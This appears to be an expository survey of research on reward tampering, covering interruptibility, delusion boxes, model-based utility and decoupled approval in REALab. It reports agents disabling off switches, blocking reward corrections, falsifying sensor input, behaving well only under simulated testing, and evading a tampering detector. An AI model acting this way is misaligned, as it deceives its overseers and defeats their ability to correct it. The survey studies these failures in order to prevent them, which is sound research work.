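The idea behind TI-ignoring agents comes from research on interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how a human could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, even though the human still prefers it to fetch boxes.

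Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether a learning algorithm does this depends on a small detail. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

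$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in $s'$, while Sarsa's uses the value of the action actually taken there. Suppose $r$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the best action is worth 10, but half of the time an operator forces a stop worth 0. Q-learning's target is then 9, while Sarsa's averages 4.5. If the agent could instead take a route worth 6 that is out of the operator's reach, Sarsa would learn to take it and Q-learning would not.

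Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions could stop the agent from doing this, so they raised the probability of interruption gradually toward its full value. They also showed that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

An interruption overrides the agent's actions for a while but, unlike a correction, leaves the reward function in place. Orseau and Armstrong assume that this function is already correct. Their idea also applies to corrections because in both cases something other than the agent's current plan will determine its later actions, and the agent ignores this when it plans.

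### Which algorithms ignore modified actions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) attributes the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy, while Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies environments in which the action that takes place can differ from the one the agent's policy specifies. It shows that whether an algorithm ignores this modification depends on whether the modification enters the equation the algorithm solves, not on whether the algorithm is on-policy. Sarsa has two natural versions in this setting. *Empirical Sarsa* updates its estimates with the action that took place, and *virtual Sarsa* with an action freshly sampled from the agent's own policy. Both are on-policy,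 but virtual Sarsa converges to the same estimates as Q-learning and ignores the modification.

They also tested evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 and 3. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, for a reward of $-3$. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended the same way:

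| Algorithm | Choice | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −3, because the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete the task | exploit | 3 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well during testing and exploit the flaw afterwards. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa received the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four algorithms because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

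Ignoring changes to later actions can also do harm, as tests in two gridworlds showed. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, whereas empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether they come from a supervisor or from whisky. A designer can get both cases right only by deciding in advance which changes to treat as part of the environment.

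These experiments used small environments and modified the agent's actions, not its reward function. Everitt and colleagues say only that the results suggest Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. Q-learning alone would not prevent reward tampering, because it normally learns from observed reward. The designer would also have to make the agent score states with its current reward function.

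### Blocking a correction is also tampering

Everitt and colleagues count blocking legitimate updates to the reward function as reward tampering, so scoring futures with the present reward function is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper. A TI-considering agent gains nothing by changing its reward function to return higher numbers, but it does gain by stopping the user from correcting that function.

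The first premise of the argument from removability therefore holds only if the agent also ignores time-inconsistency. This further change has a drawback that changing the scoring function does not, because the agent must plan on an assumption that is false whenever its settings are going to change. It cannot prepare for a correction, even a predictable one, and it won't protect a good reward function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

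The two incentives also have different causes. A standard agent inflates its reward because a different function would return higher numbers for the same states. A TI-considering agent blocks updates because a different function would lead it to act differently. It would do this even if its reward function matched the true goal, but blocking updates is harmful only when the function is a faulty proxy for that goal.

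## Rewarding the agent's model of the world instead of its observations

An agent that scores possible futures with its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function. But it can still gain by falsifying the observations the function receives. A designer can remove this incentive too by calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its sensor readings. Hibbard proposed this in 2012, in response to a thought experiment from the year before.

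### The delusion box

The thought experiment is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box applies a function $d$, and the agent receives

$$o=d(o^e).$$

At each step the agent chooses both an action in the inner environment and the program $d$ that the box will run. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged, and the agent has to explore to discover that the box can do anything else.

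A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the box being real and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without it. Using the box is then worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, since in a world without a box the agent could earn 1 at best. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

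$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds for $\bar r=0.5$ and about 0.91 for $\bar r=0.9$. An agent that already does well needs better evidence that the box exists, but it can get that evidence by exploring.

A goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations match the goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. If the shortest matching sequence of observations takes 3 steps and honest work takes 10, success through the box is worth $2^{-3}$ and honest success $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for guessing its next observation, programs the box to output something predictable and so stops observing its environment.

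The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it doesn't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that its utility function is very specialized. A designer who wants an agent to collect diamonds still needs another solution.

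### An intact reward function with false input

Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine design would not keep an agent from using the box. The notation for reward tampering shows why. Suppose the reward function receives an observation $O_t$ instead of the state itself, and write $\Theta^O_t$ for whatever determines how observations relate to the facts that matter. A current-reward-function agent then maximizes

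$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(O_t;\Theta_k),\qquad O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t).$$

The reward settings $\Theta_k$ are out of reach, as before, but the path $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$ is still open.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their gridworld, in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile, much like taping a small picture to its camera lens. The grid contains one real diamond, so the agent can earn at most 1 per step without fakes. With a fake on every visible tile, it can walk to the goal area and earn up to 4. The current reward function returns 4 for this view, and so would every later version, because the agent never changes the function.

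In this setup, covering the lens impairs the agent's steering, which relies on the same camera as the reward function. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that lens and still see where it was going, so its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

One solution is a *history-based* reward function, which takes the full record of the agent's actions and observations as input. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent had moved one step up, moved one step right and then stopped, a sequence that pushes the diamond into the goal area. Such a function exists for any task that some deterministic policy performs reliably. But a designer who can write it already knows the policy and might as well program the agent to follow it. A more useful function would recognize a finished task however the agent completed it, which would require distinguishing real diamonds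 from fakes.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard begins with the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He judges their well-being from his mental model rather than from what he sees or hears at that moment. A film on television gives him many false observations but doesn't change what he believes about his dogs.

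His design for artificial agents has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its record of actions and observations, preferring short models that make the record probable. It then evaluates its situation by the variables in this model. If $h$ is the record, $q$ the learned model and $z$ a possible history of the model's internal variables, the utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

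The record must include the agent's actions so that the agent can learn that some of them change only what it observes.

A designer can't refer to the variables of a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard therefore has the designer write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to something in its model. Until the model is good enough, a separate training objective makes the agent explore. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

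In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a hidden bit $s$ that stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. At every step the agent guesses what the bit will be at the next step, and it gets a reward of 1 if it is right. It normally observes the bit directly, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it sees.

An agent that keeps watching knows the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is $\tfrac34\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=0.875$. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the bit and is right half the time. An agent whose utility depended on the *observed* bit would do better with the box on, since it could make the box display whatever it had guessed.

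| Utility depends on | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| the observed bit | 0.875 | 1 |
| the bit in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The box affects only how much the agent knows about $s$, not $s$ itself, and a model-based agent needs that knowledge to earn utility.

Hibbard compares an agent that always watches with one that always deludes itself, but an agent could also alternate. If it looks at the bit on the step when the value may change, it can leave the box on for the next three steps and lose nothing. The design gives the agent a reason to stay informed about what affects its utility, but doesn't make it averse to false observations. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment this reason disappears once the agent's model is accurate. In his other example, a random disturbance can occur at any step, so the agent has to keep watching. He acknowledges that two examples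 don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

An agent might also get around the design by first replacing its model-based utility function with one that depends on observations. Hibbard proves that it won't, under three assumptions: the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A policy's value is an average over the observations that may come next, so another policy could be worth strictly more only if it were worth more after at least one of them. That is impossible because the agent's current policy already picks the most valuable option at every point, including any option to change itself.

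Under the third assumption, the agent leaves its utility function unchanged whenever there is a tie. Hibbard adds that the result applies to any utility function, whether or not it is model-based. The result is a version of judging changes by the present function, so his agent has separate protections for its utility function and its input.

### Belief states and the incentive to preserve the model

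Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's proposal for reinforcement learning. A planning agent often summarizes its history in a *belief state* $B_t$, such as a probability for each possible state of the world. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as input, so the reward at step $t$ is $R(B_t;\Theta)$. The agent still needs observations to keep its beliefs accurate.

When the agent plans to tape a fake diamond to its lens, its present model predicts that it will see a diamond and know the diamond is fake. In the belief state it expects, the real diamond is where it was before, so the plan earns no extra reward.

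Basing reward on the agent's predictive model makes that model a possible target for tampering. Suppose the present model records 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as $(0.9,0.1)$, and that a retrained model would record the same belief as $(0.1,0.9)$. If the reward is the first number, it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 although the diamond hasn't moved. An agent with the new model would try to get the diamond *out* of the goal area.

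A TI-considering agent foresees such a change in its later behaviour and may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, even if the retraining would make its beliefs more accurate. It could also preserve its objective by making sure that every update to the model comes with a matching update to the reward function.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions. It has no incentive to influence later models, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designer must also keep the agent from planning to use later models as a source of information.

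### A utility function on states that endorses delusion

Basing utility on the state of the world is not enough by itself, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, split each state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function $d_s$, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward signal. They then define the utility function

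$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s\big(u'(s)\big),$$

where $u'$ might give 1 for a won game and $-1$ for a lost one. A lost game with intact sensors scores $-1$. A lost game with sensors that always report 1 scores 1, as much as a win. An agent with this utility function can have a perfectly accurate model of the world, know that it has lost and that it has rewired its own sensors, and still give the situation the highest possible score.

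To exclude such cases, the utility function must depend on the inner state alone. Everitt and Hutter prove that the delusion function then drops out of the agent's objective altogether:

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s),$$

where $B(\check s\mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $\check s$ after action $a$. Hibbard objected in private correspondence that his own functions differ in spirit from these. Everitt and Hutter replied that a similar argument seems to protect both kinds.

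The condition is easy to meet in a theoretical model, where the designer decides what counts as a sensor. It is much harder to meet when the agent represents the world with a neural network, because people may be unable to tell which parts of the network represent the chessboard and which represent the sensor that observes it. Everitt and Hutter regard this as a main drawback of Hibbard's approach.

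No designer would choose $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ deliberately, but an agent that learns its utility function from rewards could still learn it. The function agrees with every reward the agent ever observes, whether or not the sensors are intact, so the data can't rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hope that the agent would start out giving such functions too little weight for them to matter.

A learner can also go wrong even when it considers only harmless utility functions. In one of their examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The first, with probability $\tfrac23$, gives $-1$ to a loss, and the second, with probability $\tfrac13$, gives $+1$. Both give 0 to the neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, it takes the report as proof that the second function is correct. Losing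 is worth 1 under that function, so the agent prefers this plan to the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match the rewards implied by its beliefs about the utility function. After a loss, those beliefs imply a reward of $-1$ with probability $\tfrac23$, while the rigged sensor reports 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids the plan. The agent evaluates permitted actions using its current uncertainty about the utility function, so it values a loss at $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$. In a toy model with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with honest sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove their result only for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

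### Can an agent learn that the reward is only a message?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turn this difficulty into a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. The designers send a high reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent must work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

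The agent has two hypotheses about its goal. One is that the world should be in a good state, and the other is that the reading should be high. Both fit the data equally well as long as nobody interferes with the reading. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8 under either hypothesis, while interference is worth 1 if the goal is a high reading and 0 if it is a good state of the world. The agent should then interfere if it gives the reading hypothesis a probability above 0.8. If the probability is lower, the agent can test the hypotheses by interfering briefly and checking its reward. The reward is high, as the reading hypothesis predicted, so the test makes the agent more confident in the wrong goal.

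For this to work, the agent must take both hypotheses seriously without strongly favouring the intended one at the start. Testing them must lose the agent little under either hypothesis, and the agent must be able to gain control of the reading. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, lists the assumption that an advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal opponent at any game it is possible to win. According to the summary, a simple system with few available actions may have no way to interfere, but internet access could give an advanced agent many.

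Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their main concerns with each. Some limit how the agent plans. A myopic agent cares only about the near future, an imitation learner copies what people do, a quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range instead of taking the best one, and a risk-averse agent avoids gambles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from human behaviour instead of a reward signal. The agent still has to learn its goal through its sensors, however, and Everitt and Hutter expect it to have the same incentive to falsify the evidence.

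A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not optimize reward. Reward shapes the agent during training, but that doesn't mean the trained agent has beliefs about where reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Cohen discusses this objection in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The objection questions whether real systems resemble the idealized agent, but doesn't dispute the reasoning about that agent.

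The same ambiguity can arise for Hibbard's agent, even though it receives its goal as a specification and doesn't have to infer it from rewards. Hibbard allows the specification to include images and recordings, and a set of photographs of John Smith looking healthy matches both the variable "John Smith is healthy" and the variable "there is a picture of a healthy John Smith". If the agent adopts the second variable as its goal, it can fill the world with pictures of a healthy John Smith while keeping an entirely accurate model of the world.

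### Reading the agent's beliefs correctly

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the agent's belief state whether the task is complete. If the function gives the wrong answer for some belief states, the agent can game it by entering them. For example, a designer might train a diamond detector on belief states from ordinary runs, and the detector might classify a certain arrangement of rocks as five diamonds. The agent could then build that arrangement, knowing that it consists of rocks, and collect the reward for five diamonds. The agent's sensors and beliefs would be accurate, and the error would be entirely in the reward function.

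The task at least looks feasible. If an agent has no incentive to tamper with its predictive model, its beliefs stay in a stable relationship with the world, so a designer can hope to learn what they mean. But the beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. In the gridworld, adding a fifth fake diamond clears the lens completely, so keeping track of where the real diamond is helps a model predict future observations. If the fakes could never come off, representing what was behind them would not help a model trained only on prediction.

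The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

The first premise of the argument from removability requires a remedy that works without improving the reward function. Current-reward-function optimization is such a remedy, but belief-based rewards fit less well. They remove the gain from simply covering a camera with pictures, even if the designer doesn't know which pictures the agent might use. But the designer has to write a reward function for a new kind of input, and the protection holds only as far as that function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

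Getting that interpretation right is a specification problem, like deciding how to reward a robot for stacking blocks. This fits Everitt and colleagues' description of input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". The first premise therefore holds only partly for input tampering, since a designer cannot fully remove the incentive to fool a reward function without improving the function.

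## Learning from feedback that the agent can corrupt

The designs described so far start from an existing reward function, but many agents have to learn what their designers want from ratings, demonstrations or corrections they receive while acting. An agent that can influence this feedback can corrupt its only evidence about its task. Scoring futures with the present reward function doesn't solve this, because corrupted feedback may already have shaped that function.

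### A reward channel made of blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, model the problem as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. It contains a true reward function for the intended task, but the agent never observes this reward, which serves only to grade it. The agent learns from feedback instead:

1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and sends a query $K_t$ to whoever provides the feedback. The query may concern the action it is taking or a different one.
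2. The provider answers with the true feedback, $D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t)$. The designer of the agent chooses the feedback function $\delta$.
3. The world moves on to $S_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the observed feedback, $\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$. The corruption function $c$ covers everything that can happen to the answer on the way.

One example is a software assistant that regularly asks its user for ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because a user with simple wishes is easier to satisfy. The user's state of mind is part of $S_{t+1}$, and the corruption is the difference between what the user now reports and what the user would have wanted without the manipulation.

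The model does not distinguish reward-function tampering from input tampering. Kumar and colleagues argue that tampering with the function that computes feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same feedback in both cases. This is true for an agent that learns only from the numbers it receives, but not for a current-reward-function agent, which can query the function directly.

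REALab is a simulated 3D world with no reward channel, so all feedback has to pass through *registers*, physical objects that store a number. The usual register consists of two blocks, and the number is the distance between them along one axis. The feedback provider writes a number by moving one block, called the offset block, and the agent reads it by measuring the gap. But the agent can also pick up and move the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts only one reading, because the provider puts it back in place at the next step, while moving the other block corrupts every later reading too.

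The experimenters can measure corruption exactly, as the difference between the number written and the number read, but they can't tell whether the agent was seeking the higher number or just bumped into a block. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the register working, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

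### Why the corruption has to have limits

If $c$ can be any function, no agent can learn its task. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking a cake. These may be the true rewards. But the true rewards could also be 0 and 0.8, with a channel that turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$. Every possible world has a mirror image of this kind, with true rewards

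$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s)$$

and exactly the same observations. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it can't tell them apart. After $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. It follows that no agent can push its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. (Regret is the true reward an agent misses out on, compared with an agent that knew its world from the start.)

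Limiting the number of corrupt states is still not enough to keep regret low. The same paper considers an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize true reward. Even if at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely, and high rewards are common, its regret in some worlds approaches $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, regret approaches 0.9 per step. This happens because, after exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

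An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. A corrupt state can therefore appear to have a high reward, with no other observation to contradict it. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues called such states "self-aggrandising" and proposed *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one.

Their smallest example has two states, at most one of them corrupt, and rewards of 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be $(0,1)$, but also $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, since either observation might be false. A decoupled agent receives a report of both states' rewards in each state. If both reports are $(0,1)$, the true rewards must be $(0,1)$, because both reports could be false only if both states were corrupt.

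Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, because a majority of those reports must be correct.

### One action to take, another to ask about

Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, applies this idea to a supervisor who rates actions. The supervisor's approval $\delta(s,k)$ is a rating of how good action $k$ would be in state $s$, including its long-term consequences. The agent is therefore approval-directed, which means it takes the action with the highest expected approval and doesn't plan ahead.

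An ordinary approval learner requests a rating of the action it is taking. If this action tampers with the feedback, the rating arrives after the feedback has been corrupted, so the agent never gets an accurate rating of tampering. The supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step.

Decoupled approval avoids the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks about the second, $k$. It then learns only from the rating of $k$:

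$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

Here $\tilde d$ is the observed rating and $\alpha$ is the step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient makes $k$ more likely, so a high rating of $k$ raises its probability under the policy. If the agent always set $k=a$, this would be the standard policy-gradient method.

The proof requires the corruption to be *additive* and *query-independent*, meaning that

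$$c(s',k,d)=d+c_{s'}.$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ can depend on the state $s'$ to which the agent's action leads, and can be as large as one likes, but it has to be the same for every query. The expected update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

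In the second part, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations because the offset depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the agent drew the two independently. The last factor is zero:

$$\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely. A bonus that all queries share therefore has no effect on average, and the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. When $k=a$, the offset and the gradient depend on the same action, so the average of their product no longer splits into a product of averages.

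### Work and a button

Suppose the agent can either do useful work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button. Pressing has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to any feedback that arrives at that step. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent presses.

| Learning method | Average feedback about work | Average feedback about pressing | Lead of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval learning | 1 | 10 | −9 |
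| Decoupled, button inflates all feedback | 1 + 10p | 10p | 1 |
| Decoupled, button inflates only feedback about pressing | 1 | 10p | 1 − 10p |

In the second row, the agent still sometimes presses the button and receives inflated ratings when it does. But these ratings are as likely to be about work as ratings at any other step, so work stays ahead by 1 for any $p$.

If the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of pressing, the expected update is $-\alpha\,p(1-p)$ times work's lead over pressing. For an agent that starts at $p=0.5$, ordinary learning gives an expected update of $+2.25\alpha$, toward pressing, and decoupled learning gives $-0.25\alpha$, toward work. Individual decoupled updates still contain the 10, so they are noisy and correct only on average.

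The third row violates the assumption because the button raises the feedback about one query and not the others. Uesato and colleagues call this a self-aggrandizing action. Training favors work over pressing only while $p$ is below 0.1. Above that, it makes pressing more common until the agent does little else, as happens to an agent that starts at $p=0.5$. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold with high probability if the agent chooses such actions rarely enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

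### What "incentive" means for a learning algorithm

For the planning agents in the earlier designs, having an incentive to tamper meant that tampering was an instrumental goal. Uesato and colleagues instead ask what a training procedure tends to produce, without assuming that the agent has a utility function, and they define two kinds of incentive.

A learning algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policies converge, with probability 1, to a policy that maximizes true approval in every state. This definition concerns only the policy that training converges to.

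It has *aligned update incentives* if the average update never lowers true approval, in any state, at any point in training:

$$\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1})\ge\bar R(\theta_t),\qquad \bar R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{k\sim\pi_\theta}[\delta(s,k)],$$

where $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ is the average of the parameters the agent might have after the next update.

The proofs don't cover all of the method's practical uses. For the policy-gradient version, Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives when the policy is a mixture of two fixed strategies. They also prove that this version converges to the best policy if expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. Their Q-learning version provably converges when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Neither definition covers how a trained network generalizes to situations that were not in its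 training.

The Q-learning version also revealed a less obvious route to tampering. The action and the query are independent at any single step, but the policy changes during training. When the agent favours the button, it presses it more often and asks about pressing it more often. Over the whole of training, questions about pressing therefore coincide with inflated ratings, even though the questions don't cause the inflation. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving larger updates to rarer queries.

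They tested the correction in a tiny environment with the same numbers as the button example, and ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval learning, in none. A causal diagram of one step would contain no path from the query to the corruption, so a designer who relied on that diagram would have missed the problem.

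### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested neural-network agents in a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. All feedback passes through blocks in the same world as the agent.

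The approval signal came from a simulated supervisor, not from people. To produce that signal, the experimenters first trained a network with secure rewards, which bypass the registers, and then used its estimates of each action's value. This supervisor was good at the task but had not been trained to recognize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, with 5,000 evaluation episodes.

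| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The baseline had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that.

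The fair test of decoupling is to compare the two policy-gradient agents that learned from approval, where decoupling lowered tampering from 18% to 6%. Their returns, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to tell apart, since returns varied by up to almost 1 between seeds. The larger drop from 78% to 6% can't be credited to decoupling alone, because the standard agent learned from rewards and planned ahead, while the approval agents had a supervisor that already knew how to solve the task.

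The ordinary approval agents collected apples as intended until their path took them next to a register, then tampered by picking it up. Because they looked only one step ahead, they never went out of their way to reach one. How much decoupling helps therefore depends on whether a good policy's route passes opportunities to tamper. In a second task, where the supervisor penalized tampering, both policy-gradient agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, and decoupling made no visible difference.

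One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each, where corruption was on a larger scale than reward. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

The experimenters trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering. When they tested it on a standard agent it had not seen before, it detected every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 0.5. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff.

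A detector that had caught every case of tampering became unreliable once an agent had a reason to evade it, which is Goodhart's law applied to the detector. The same detector reduced the baseline agent's tampering from 6% to 2%, presumably because that agent gained nothing from the blocks and so had no reason to evade detection. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

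These 2020 results come from agents that took roughly 100 million steps in a simulated world, far more actions than a human supervisor could rate. Decoupling may also make each rating harder, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action that the agent doesn't take. However, Uesato and colleagues don't believe that REALab satisfies their assumption about corruption, so the method worked in a setting somewhat outside the conditions of its proof.

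### Errors that decoupling cannot remove

With decoupled approval, the agent learns to follow the supervisor's true approval, including the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor wrongly assigned an approval of 2 to pressing the button, the agent would compare $1+10p$ for work with $2+10p$ for pressing and would learn to press.

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues treats the boat that circles in Coast Runners, the short-circuited shower sensor and an agent that hijacks its reward channel as one problem. In all three, the observed reward differs from the true one, and the same corruption function can represent the difference. On this account, tampering has no distinct structure. But decoupling works only when the error depends on the agent's circumstances when it receives the feedback, as it does with the sensor. A reward function that overvalues green blocks makes the same error wherever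 the agent consults it, so a majority vote would repeat the mistake. This matters for the argument from removability, because decoupling can separate two kinds of error that the formalism treats as one.

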